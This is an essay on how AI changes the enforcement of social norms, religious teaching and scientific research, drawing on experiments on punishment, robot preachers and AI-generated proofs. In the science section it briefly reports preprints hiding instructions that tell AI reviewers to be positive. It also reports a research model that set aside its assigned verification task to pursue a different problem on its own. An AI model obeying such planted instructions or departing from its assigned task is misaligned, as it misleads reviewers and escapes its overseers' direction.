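In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including Kenyan herders, Siberian hunters and city workers in Ghana. In one game, the first player divided a day's local wage with a second player, who had no say. A third player, who had received half a day's wage, could punish the first by giving up a fifth of it to take away three times that amount. When the first player gave nothing, two-thirds of third players punished. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to more than 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate game without punishment.

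People sometimes punish cooperation as well as selfishness. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a common-fund game for ten rounds. In some cities, students punished people who matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as people who gave less. Revenge seems to have been one motive, because students did this more after being punished themselves. Cooperation was lower in cities where this kind of punishment was common. Average contributions by city ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of students' money.

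Researchers disagree about how much of this happens outside laboratories. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but argues that ethnographic and historical evidence doesn't show that it does so in everyday life. *Human and nonhuman norms* likewise reports considerable disagreement about why people punish and how often. An anonymous student who pays to punish a stranger in an experiment doesn't have to meet that stranger afterwards. Neighbours may rely more on gossip and coldness, which burden the punisher less.

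### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

In 1992 Boyd and Richerson modelled groups whose members punished rule-breakers and people who failed to punish them. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* reports that punishment in this model could stabilise any behaviour, not only cooperation.

If everyone in the block follows this strategy, a resident who plays music late is worse off for it, and so is one who keeps quiet but never complains about others. Residents who comply and punish lose very little, because hardly anyone breaks the rule. So nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, whatever the rule is.

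*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish those who merely fail to punish. Harmful rules may not need that kind of punishment to survive. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues changed the common-fund game so that every dollar paid in returned only 80 cents, split equally among four people, which meant that contributing made the group poorer. Participants still contributed an average of 3.4 units a round when they could punish one another, compared with 0.7 when they couldn't. Those who could punish ended up with less money.

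The researchers then showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing how most others would judge each contribution. More than half chose "very inappropriate" for giving nothing, although giving nothing was best for everyone. People probably brought this rule from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have followed a personal moral ideal instead of a social norm.

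The participation premise therefore can't rest on human enforcement alone. The people in this experiment enforced the rule themselves, at their own expense, and it made them worse off. A norm can also last despite the damage it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bicchieri's example of corruption, which can survive even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

### What neighbours learn from a missing knock

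Human enforcement can make norms responsive to people's interests because it takes effort. If several residents start working late shifts and want to cook and talk at ten at night, a quiet-hours rule can lapse without a meeting, because neighbours who no longer believe in it have little reason to go through an awkward conversation to defend it.

In the example above, suppose residents who support the rule punish a fifth of the breaches they hear, and the others never punish. Five neighbours hear each breach, and breaking the rule is still worth 2.

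| Residents who support the rule | Chance of a sanction | Expected penalty | Does it pay to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 4.0 | Yes |
| 50% | 41% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 25% | 23% | 1.4 | No |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | No |

The rule collapses once support falls below about 39 per cent. With 20 neighbours in earshot, it would survive until support fell to about 10 per cent. So a small minority can uphold a norm if enough people are watching, as they often are on social media. Human enforcement is then much less responsive.

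Neighbours also make exceptions. They don't knock to complain when they hear a crying baby or a man with dementia shouting in the night, even if nobody considered such cases when the rule took hold. If nobody complains about birthday parties either, residents learn that parties are allowed, and the rule has changed. The same discretion lets people excuse their friends and pester a family they dislike.

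Open defiance can speed up change. When residents hear music at ten and no complaint follows, they may revise their beliefs about what others do and approve of. Abbink and colleagues found tentative evidence of this. Participants who saw a record of 19 rounds of a game without punishment were less critical of giving nothing than those who saw only the instructions. When the game allowed punishment, seeing the record made no statistically significant difference.

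### When people misjudge one another

These signals fail if people punish breaches of a rule they privately dislike. In one study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A landlord who turned a couple away to avoid disapproval would have been following a rule that hardly anybody supported.

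Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) compare unpopular norms to Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone praises an invisible robe for fear of looking stupid or unfit for office. In their computer model, a few true believers pressure their neighbours, some of whom comply and enforce the norm themselves, until a rule that most people oppose appears to have general support.

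It is harder to explain why people enforce an unpopular norm than why they comply with one. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people enforce such norms to show that they comply out of conviction and not because of pressure. They found this behaviour in laboratory experiments involving a wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, qualify the argument by noting that enforcement doesn't always convince audiences, who often suspect the enforcer's motives.

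Punishment may make a norm look more popular than it is. Abbink and colleagues showed 30 people records of games in which players had punished one another to very different extents. Those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing. Since the researchers paid them for predicting the most common answer, their answers partly reflect what they thought other people believed. The sample was small, and the games with more punishment may have differed in other ways, such as how much players contributed.

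### A sensor in the stairwell

Now suppose the landlord installs an AI system that recognises late music and fines the tenant responsible. It catches 95 per cent of breaches at almost no cost, and a fine hurts as much as the neighbours' sanction did. The expected penalty is 5.7 whether all the residents support the rule or none do. Even if they all work late shifts, each of them is still better off keeping quiet.

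On Bicchieri's account, the rule stops being a social norm once residents stop believing that others approve of it. They then obey it only to avoid the penalty, whatever others do. But the stairwell is just as quiet when everyone fears the fine as when everyone supports the rule. If seeing penalties leads people to infer disapproval, as the experiment by Abbink and colleagues suggests, automatic fines could also produce pluralistic ignorance without anyone pretending.

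A crude sensor would fine the man with dementia. A better system could tell him apart from a stereo, and one built on a language model could ask what had happened and take the answer into account. AI enforcement could therefore still allow exceptions, but only those that the landlord had allowed or the system had learned to make, and neighbours would no longer work out new ones among themselves.

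Defiance carries a heavier penalty when AI enforces a norm, but it can still send a signal. If a tenant plays music in protest and pays the fine, her neighbours hear the music and notice that nobody knocks to complain. If the system cuts the power to her speakers before the first note, they hear nothing. Similarly, when a social media platform blocks a post before publication, other users never learn that somebody wanted to break the rule.

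Automating enforcement also removes the people who could refuse to carry it out. A caretaker can ignore a violation, and a police officer can decline to make an arrest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even democratic states rely on widespread voluntary compliance to keep order and collect taxes, and could not do either by constant coercion. That reliance gives large numbers of people a way to resist rules they reject, which cheap automatic enforcement would weaken.

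AI can change norms without punishing anyone, by changing what seems usual. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped to write roughly 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent in corporate ones. The paper distinguishes common usage from norms. A common phrase gains authority only when people and institutions adopt it and treat it as correct. A writing assistant that flags every departure from the phrase could encourage this, even though nobody disapproves of the alternatives.

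### What automated moderation has done so far

Most of the evidence on automatic enforcement comes from social media. It is indirect, because moderation systems enforce a company's written rules, which may not match what users expect of one another.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just high enough for software to act against them with those that scored slightly lower. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in short threads, even by other people. The comment's author also broke the rules less often for a while. Hiding comments had no clear effect. Automatic sanctions can therefore change behaviour, at least where someone notices them.

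In 2020, after the pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled from the previous quarter, to more than 11 million between April and June. About half of the appeals succeeded, compared with about a quarter before. YouTube had chosen to accept more mistakes so that it would miss fewer harmful videos. Only about 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, so these figures don't measure the overall error rate. Today's systems are also far more capable.

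Software can also miss written exceptions to the rules. In October 2020 Instagram's system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its photographs showed nipples. Instagram's policy allowed such pictures for this purpose. Facebook, which owned Instagram, restored the post after the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, selected the case. A tenant fined by a sensor for a birthday party would have no written exception to appeal to, only the memory that neighbours used not to mind.

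The apparent source of a sanction matters too. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientist Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had harassed others with a racist slur. He varied the accounts' follower counts and the apparent race of their owners. Only rebukes from apparently white men with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. If disapproval works because people care who disapproves, a penalty they know comes from software may deter them without persuading them. *Punish and Voice*, which combines laboratory experiments with simulations, found that communicating a norm boosted cooperation and that material punishment helped maintain it. An AI system could explain the rule whenever it imposed a penalty, but the explanation would be misleading if people no longer supported the rule.

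These studies show that automated sanctions can deter people and automated systems make mistakes. They don't test whether automated enforcement makes a norm last longer after people stop supporting it. A direct test would give some groups automatic sanctions and others human ones, change the game halfway through so that the rule becomes harmful, and measure how long each group keeps following it.

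### Why people might prefer a machine

A machine can treat the same noise the same way whoever makes it, whereas neighbours may complain about an immigrant family's music and ignore a friend's at the same volume. AI systems have biases too, and the experiments on transmission showed that language models add some stereotypes of their own. But a landlord or regulator can test a system for bias by giving it the same recording with different names attached, which is hard to do with a neighbour.

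Automatic enforcement could also reduce retaliation. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, participants didn't know who had punished them, yet many seem to have taken revenge on generous players, presumably because those players were the most likely to have punished them. If people know that a machine imposed the fine, they have no neighbour to blame. Taking people out of enforcement helps more where their punishments are violent. Abbink and colleagues mention so-called honour killings of rape victims, which relatives carry out to enforce norms of sexual purity.

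Penalties could also be milder. If the chance of a sanction is one in three, the sanction must exceed 6 to deter someone who gains 2 by breaking the norm. If the chance is 95 per cent, a sanction of just over 2.1 is enough. Tenants might reasonably prefer a small, predictable fine to months of hostility from their neighbours.

A landlord can also change the sensor's starting time from nine to ten in a few seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's point that social norms, unlike laws, have no simple way to be changed on purpose. If tenants chose the starting time by secret ballot every year, the rule might match their wishes better than it did when they enforced it themselves. A ballot would also reveal whether everyone had been obeying a rule that nobody wanted. If the landlord alone controls the setting, tenants lose the influence they had as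 enforcers and gain nothing in return.

A ballot would still lose some of the information the knocking provided, because a tenant who can't sleep gets the same single vote as one who barely notices the noise. Under the old arrangement, the tenant who couldn't sleep was much more likely to get out of bed and complain.

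## Religion when AI teaches and preaches

Religious doctrine poses a difficulty for the premise that human participation keeps culture responsive to human interests. Few believers think a vote can change what God commands. If doctrine comes from God, people didn't create it, and whether it suits them doesn't show whether it is right. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, declared that the Church's teaching office is not above the word of God but serves it. Believers may also think that a painful rule serves their deepest interest, which is salvation, so a doctor and a monk can disagree about whether a long fast has harmed the monk.

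Religions nonetheless often change in ways that suit people's worldly interests, and believers can accept such changes without thinking that anyone has overruled God.

### How doctrine responds to people

The Quran lets people who are ill skip fasting in Ramadan but tells them to make up the days later. It doesn't mention diabetes, so a scholar has to decide whether a man with diabetes is excused, and one who has talked to doctors and diabetics may decide differently from one who hasn't. Jewish tradition explicitly gives the job of interpretation to people. In a story in the Talmud, rabbis are arguing about whether an oven is ritually pure when a voice from heaven takes one side. A rabbi on the other side replies that the Torah is "not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands.

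Leaders sometimes change a practice outright. In 1890 Wilford Woodruff, president of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told members to stop entering plural marriages. The US government was by then moving to confiscate the church's property, and Woodruff said God had shown him what would happen if members continued the practice. Some members rejected the change, and their successors formed churches that still practise polygamy. The reform shows that worldly pressure can change a doctrine, but much of it came from outside the church, not from wives who were unhappy with the practice.

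People can also leave a religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) cite a Pew Research Center survey in which about 35 per cent of US adults had left the religion they were raised in.

### Teachers who live by what they teach

Most religious claims are hard to check, so a learner has to judge the teacher. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would go against the interests of someone who didn't hold the belief. Jackson, Yam and colleagues give the standard example in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*: someone says a blue mushroom is safe and then eats one. Fasting, celibacy and giving away money can show religious belief in the same way.

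A preacher's sacrifices can be evidence of his sincerity. Suppose a learner thinks a new preacher is as likely to be sincere as not, and that 60 per cent of sincere preachers would turn down a comfortable salary but only 10 per cent of insincere ones would. If the preacher turns it down, the chance that he is sincere rises from 50 to 86 per cent. An AI preacher has no salary to refuse and no hunger to endure. Its operator can make it praise poverty whether or not anyone believes in poverty, so the praise doesn't change her estimate.

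A sincere teacher can still be wrong. The Xhosa who slaughtered their herds gave their neighbours about as strong a display of belief as anyone could, and it helped to spread a ruinous prophecy. But demanding practices can also make a religion more responsive to human interests, because a preacher who keeps the fast learns how it affects the body. If he faints, he has a reason to reconsider who should be exempt. This safeguard is weaker when a celibate priest teaches about marriage, and an AI teacher lacks it, although it can learn from believers who describe how the fast affected them.

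Jackson and colleagues cite surveys in which adults who had seen more of these displays as children were more religious, or had stayed religious for longer. Such children usually grew up in devout homes, which might explain the results without Henrich's theory. By using robot preachers, the researchers could change the teacher without changing people's upbringing.

### Robots in two temples

Jackson and colleagues ran two studies in temples and one online. In the temples, they paid visitors to complete a survey and measured how much of the payment the visitors gave back.

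| Setting | Participants | Credibility of machine compared with human | Commitment with machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple, Kyoto | 398 | 3.12 versus 3.51 out of 5 | 68% versus 80% donated |
| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 | 1.15 points lower out of 5 | About 27% less money donated |
| US Christians, online | 274 | 4.40 versus 7.55 out of 10 | 5.41 versus 6.41 out of 10 |

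In Kyoto, visitors heard a sermon from either a human priest or Mindar, an android that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and preaches for 25 minutes. Those who heard Mindar rated it 0.45 standard deviations less credible than the others rated the priest. They also donated less, even after the researchers allowed for beliefs and earlier donations. However, visitors weren't assigned at random, and the sermons differed. Only 39 per cent of those who heard Mindar believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of those who heard the priest. The gap in donations was large among visitors who found human priests credible and close to zero among those who didn't, as one would expect if people gave less because Mindar lacked a priest's credibility.

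The Singapore study was a better test because the researchers randomly chose whether a robot or a human preached each day, and both gave the same sermon from the Tao Te Ching. Visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple as less credible and were slightly less willing to hand out flyers or pass on the message. But the study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

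In the online study, everyone read the same sermon, written by a researcher, but half were told that an AI program had produced it. Their expected commitment if they heard it at their own church was about 0.4 standard deviations lower than that of the other participants. The researchers traced this to a belief that the AI had less of a mind than a human, which made it seem less credible and less likeable. The study took place before ChatGPT existed, so few participants could have known AI as a source of useful advice.

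None of the three studies tested a human preacher reading out a sermon that AI wrote, which is how preachers now usually use AI. Henrich's theory suggests that the congregation would lose little if it could still see how the preacher lived. The studies also measured donations and commitment, which religious institutions need, but not whether worshippers were better off. People may be using good judgement when they give less to a temple whose preacher believes nothing.

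### Sermons, prayers and legal questions

Surveys of American clergy give very different figures for AI use, largely because their questions differ. In Barna's *New Research*, a survey of 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, 24 per cent wrote or edited sermons with AI, half used it to generate ideas, and 13 per cent never used it. ChurchTechToday, a trade site whose readers are probably keener on technology than most, reports that 64 per cent of preachers used AI in preparing sermons in 2026, up from 43 per cent in 2024, though preparation can mean just looking up a commentary.

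In autumn 2025, about two-thirds of some 6,000 congregations reported no use of generative AI, according to Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026). That share was 79 per cent among congregations with 50 or fewer weekly worshippers and 24 per cent among those with more than 250. A pastor may also use a chatbot privately without the congregation ever discussing it. Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* reports that only 5 per cent of churches have guidelines on AI.

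Worshippers also consult AI directly. About four in ten American Christians use it for prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, according to Christianity Daily. Citing another Barna release, Christianity Daily reports that roughly a third of practising Christians think AI's spiritual advice is as valuable as a pastor's. This seems to conflict with the robot studies, but someone who values an AI's answer about a Bible passage may still not want the AI to lead them in worship.

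Muslims can ask a growing range of chatbots about religious law. In *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, Ahmad (2026) finds that some are presented as educational tools, while others give answers that resemble a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a point of law. The man with diabetes could get such an answer in seconds. Ahmad asks whether reliance on these chatbots will weaken the role of the *ulama*, the trained scholars, and whether government-backed models will concentrate the power to interpret.

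A machine can also be easier to confide in. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) liked that AI was outside their social circle, so its guidance didn't threaten how others saw them. But some feared that arguing with the AI could place it between them and God.

### Accuracy and authority

Some objections to AI in religion would disappear if it never misquoted scripture. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that American pastors overwhelmingly worry that AI could misinterpret the Bible, but most don't want it to avoid difficult theological questions. Better software might satisfy these pastors. Father Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Silicon Valley, says in an America Magazine interview, *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026), that ChatGPT or Claude will already do a better job than a priest who hasn't prepared.

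Other objections concern who may speak, and these would remain even if AI were accurate. Catholic canon law reserves the homily, the sermon at Mass, to a priest or deacon. Even a learned layperson can't ordinarily give it, so the rule isn't mainly about accuracy. In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV told the priests of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, saying that a true homily shares faith and that AI will never be able to do that. Cameli (2026), in *Priests*, makes a similar plea and extends it to parents, teachers and catechists. Leo devoted his first encyclical, a letter of formal teaching called *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

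Islam has no central priesthood, but its scholars have long cared who passes on religious knowledge. The ninth-century scholar Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj opens his collection of the Prophet's sayings with material on how to judge the people who pass them on. He quotes an earlier scholar's warning that this knowledge is religion, so people should consider whom they take it from. The warning is partly about accuracy, since dishonest narrators invented sayings. But scholars also examined narrators' piety and conduct, which a chatbot doesn't have.

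Jewish legal scholars considered artificial participants centuries before computers. In a ruling published in 1712, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem, a humanlike creature made by mystical means, could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not. The ten are members of a community with shared obligations, so no amount of knowledge would have qualified the golem.

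The Latter-day Saints' 2024 principles allow the church to use AI to support people's connection with God but not to replace it, and require a label on AI content whose authorship might mislead. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) says this is probably the closest that any guidance it reviewed came to addressing sermons. It also quotes a pastor who asks why the Holy Spirit wouldn't work through AI. In a Lifeway Research survey reported by Christianity Daily, however, 55 per cent of pastors objected that God has always communicated through human beings and that AI is not a person.

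The theologian Brad East tells the National Catholic Reporter that the drudgery of writing a sermon is part of the point, because he doesn't want pastors to preach from scripture they haven't studied. This concern is separate from accuracy and authority, and it would apply even to a perfect sermon if the preacher had merely downloaded it.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to remove these objections. Studying Congregations reports that the congregations that use AI most are also the most likely to set a limit on it, usually a theological one that keeps it out of sermons. But such limits can protect the preacher's office without protecting the congregation. A priest who reads out text written by AI still satisfies canon law, and a human scholar can also give a diabetic man dangerous advice.

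### The power to accept or refuse

Creating doctrine matters least for keeping an established religion responsive. Its founding texts are usually old, and new interpretations drafted by AI would change nothing until people adopted them. Witness matters more, because believers can see whether teachers keep their own rules and what happens to those who do. But this helps only if believers are free to remain unconvinced, so acceptance matters most. The man with diabetes decides whose ruling to follow, and members who rejected Woodruff's reform could keep the old practice alive for generations.

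Human authorities often restrict people's freedom to question or leave a religion. Some countries punish people for leaving Islam, and a teenager who doubts her parents' faith may depend on them for a home. An AI adviser could help her think through doubts she can't safely mention to anyone else.

It could also influence what she decides. Israelsen and colleagues asked 20 language models about every possible conversion among 14 religious identities, including atheism. In each case, a simulated user had belonged to one all their life and felt drawn to another. A further model scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28. For each model, the researchers calculated the average of

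|J − L|,

where J is its mean score for joining a religion and L its mean score for leaving it. A model that scores 5 for becoming a Sikh and 3 for ceasing to be one has a gap of 2.

Israelsen and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models' answers favoured joining and staying in the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, and were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. No model urged anyone to convert, and the study didn't test whether the answers would change a real person's mind. The researchers also decline to call the differences bias, since religions vary in how readily they accept newcomers. Still, these differences could affect far more people than the preferences of a priest in one parish, because GPT models alone had about 77 per cent of the worldwide market, according to an estimate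 the researchers cite.

AI may also leave people with fewer believers to learn from. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the computer scientist David Wingate says that AI systems encourage users to discuss their problems with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with clergy.

A system that agrees with everyone would cause a different problem. Some users quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) complain that AI reinforces what people already prefer, whereas religious teaching is supposed to challenge those preferences. Such a system would bring religion closer to people's preferences, but not necessarily to their interests. It could tell both a man who finds fasting unpleasant and a man whose diabetes makes fasting dangerous that they may eat.

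## Science when AI produces the findings

Scientists, like believers, are trying to find out things that don't depend on what people want, such as whether a drug works or a theorem is true. Experiments and proofs settle these questions, and whether a proof is sound doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine wrote it. Science therefore looks like the part of culture best able to do without human judges.

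Most truths are of no use to anyone. An exact count of the grains of sand on a beach, for example, would help nobody. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science aims at significant truths, and that significance depends on people's needs and curiosity. He compared scientific theories to maps. A geological map of London and a map of its underground railway can both be accurate, but a commuter needs only the railway map.

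Kitcher called science "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that well-informed representatives of everyone's interests would choose after hearing one another out. They would also have to accept its methods and the uses of its results. No country's science meets this standard, but the standard draws attention to parts of research that have little to do with finding answers, such as choosing the questions and deciding how to use the results.

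Suppose farm workers in a hot, poor district keep falling ill with kidney disease. Somebody has to choose to study the disease, find the cause, check the finding, understand how the cause does its damage, and change how people work. An AI system could find and check answers perfectly, but the workers would still gain nothing if people had asked it to study baldness instead, or if the farm owners ignored what it found.

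### The 3SUM proof

One AI discovery from 2026 shows how people and machines now divide this work. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster methods for two classic problems in computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. For decades the best methods took roughly n² steps for n numbers and n³ steps for n points, and many researchers came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

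An Anthropic employee told an internal Claude research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, which nobody had asked it to do. The session produced 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, without any human input.

The central step multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers to get only some entries of the result. One could calculate those entries one at a time, or use a fast method to calculate every entry and discard most of them. Claude started from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones. It then skipped every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other methods and failed.

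Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified, strengthened and extended it, with some help from the public version of Claude. They replaced one part of Claude's argument with results that other researchers had already proved. They left out slightly faster but much more complicated versions, and they avoided specialist language so that non-experts could follow the main idea. They also used the algorithm to refute three more conjectures.

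The algorithm will not make route planners faster. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and this comparison leaves out fixed overhead that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. The result matters because researchers had spent years proving that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for others, mainly to show that the other problems were hard. Because of those proofs, one algorithm now gives faster methods for many problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. The result also raises new questions, such as whether an algorithm can find three points in a line among n points in far fewer than n² steps.

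In this case, a machine found the answer, and people did much of the work of explaining it and deciding why it mattered. This doesn't show that the work required people. A model might have written an equally clear paper if asked.

### Checking proofs and checking medicines

After the paper was complete, Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

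Machine checking can also be stricter than human checking. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A program can check every step of a proof that long if someone first writes it in a form the program can read. Machine checking should make false results rarer in mathematics.

Other sciences have nothing like Lean. A model may generate the hypothesis that heat and dehydration cause the kidney disease, but to test it, somebody has to give some of the workers shade, water and rest breaks and then follow their health for years. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes an analysis that compares using AI to speed up science with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If the kidney study takes four years, three of them spent following the workers,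 an AI that did everything else instantly would shorten it by only a quarter.

If AI speeds up producing hypotheses more than it speeds up testing them, untested hypotheses will pile up. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI increases its supply from ten to twenty. If the staff pick ten at random, they will discover no more than before. They gain only if somebody can tell which ten are more likely to be true or more useful. As hypotheses become easier to produce, judging their significance therefore becomes more valuable, and people have many more of these judgements to make.

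Peer reviewers are supposed to make such judgements, since they assess whether a paper is important as well as correct. In November 2025 *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had judged about 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, to be written entirely by AI. Earlier that year the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. AI reviewers may be good at catching mistakes, but if language models prefer the same kind of prose, as the experiments with advertisements suggest, they may also favour papers for reasons unrelated to their importance.

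The more papers there are, the harder it is to judge which are important. A journal or website could limit how many papers each person may submit, but the limit would apply regardless of the papers' importance. If it were two a month, a mathematician with three major results would have to hold one back, while someone with two trivial results could submit both.

### Which questions scientists study

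The largest study of AI and research topics is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026). They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers used AI. The papers were published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model identified 310,957 that did, or 0.75 per cent, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

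Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantages in output and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 for teams that didn't.

Hao and colleagues used software that represents each paper as a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how much of that space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields. AI papers also led to 22 per cent less engagement among scientists in later work. The researchers conclude that AI draws scientists towards areas that already have plenty of data.

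This comparison doesn't fully support the claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics in science. Papers that use AI share methods and describe them in similar words, which could account for part of the gap. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest can still cover everything they did before. Most of the AI papers used older AI techniques, so the evidence on language models is preliminary. The narrowing would become a serious problem if the share of AI papers grew and they replaced work on neglected subjects.

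Papers that use AI may be more original even if they cover a narrower range of topics. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million publications for creativity, combining novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools were especially likely to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new terms. One of the measures needs ten years of citations, so these results too are mostly about older AI. Both studies could be right, since individual papers can become more creative while papers as a group become more alike, as Doshi and Hauser found with short stories.

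The farm workers have a stake in which topics get less attention. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that if AI concentrates attention on questions that suit computers, researchers who study socially important problems with little data will be at a disadvantage. A district with few clinics has few blood tests on record, so a young scientist who needs publications will do better with a database of hospital patients in a rich country.

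Funders could correct this, but their choices may also reinforce it. Ding and colleagues cite research by Qian and colleagues (2026) on proposals to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. In that research, proposals written with AI assistance were more likely to be funded but differed less from earlier research.

James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, leads a research group that expects local incentives to keep pushing scientists to improve on what they already know. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, the group calls for AI systems tuned to surprise, which would help scientists observe and experiment in new ways. Such systems would probably widen the range of topics. But a surprising result can be useless, and the cause of the kidney disease might be important without being surprising.

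### The Fields medallists' objection

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. It concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

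The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists see solving problems as a proxy for understanding, and they argue that AI companies now pursue the proxy because it advertises their models. They fear a flood of true-or-false results that nobody absorbs. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to explain methods or credit earlier work. They worry about students, who develop their skills by working on research problems. They accept that AI could also speed up understanding.

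Three months earlier, Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, had also described human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis. But he argues that some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others, including himself, mainly want to solve problems, and that neither attitude is wrong.

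The economist Joshua Gans is less sympathetic. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he points out that mathematicians set the prize problems themselves, offered the money for solutions and never excluded computers. He adds that students can still work on a problem after somebody has solved it.

Gowers's childhood gives some support to this last point. When he was about 11, he tried to prove the cubes case of Fermat's Last Theorem, without knowing that Leonhard Euler had proved it two centuries earlier. He failed, but while playing with cubes he noticed that taking differences repeatedly leads to a constant. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. The same thing happens with fourth and higher powers, though it takes more steps. When his teachers covered the subject years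 later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

People can learn from a problem that somebody else has solved. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, and part of the attraction was that the full theorem was still open. A student who can ask an AI for the answer needs much more self-discipline to work on the problem without asking.

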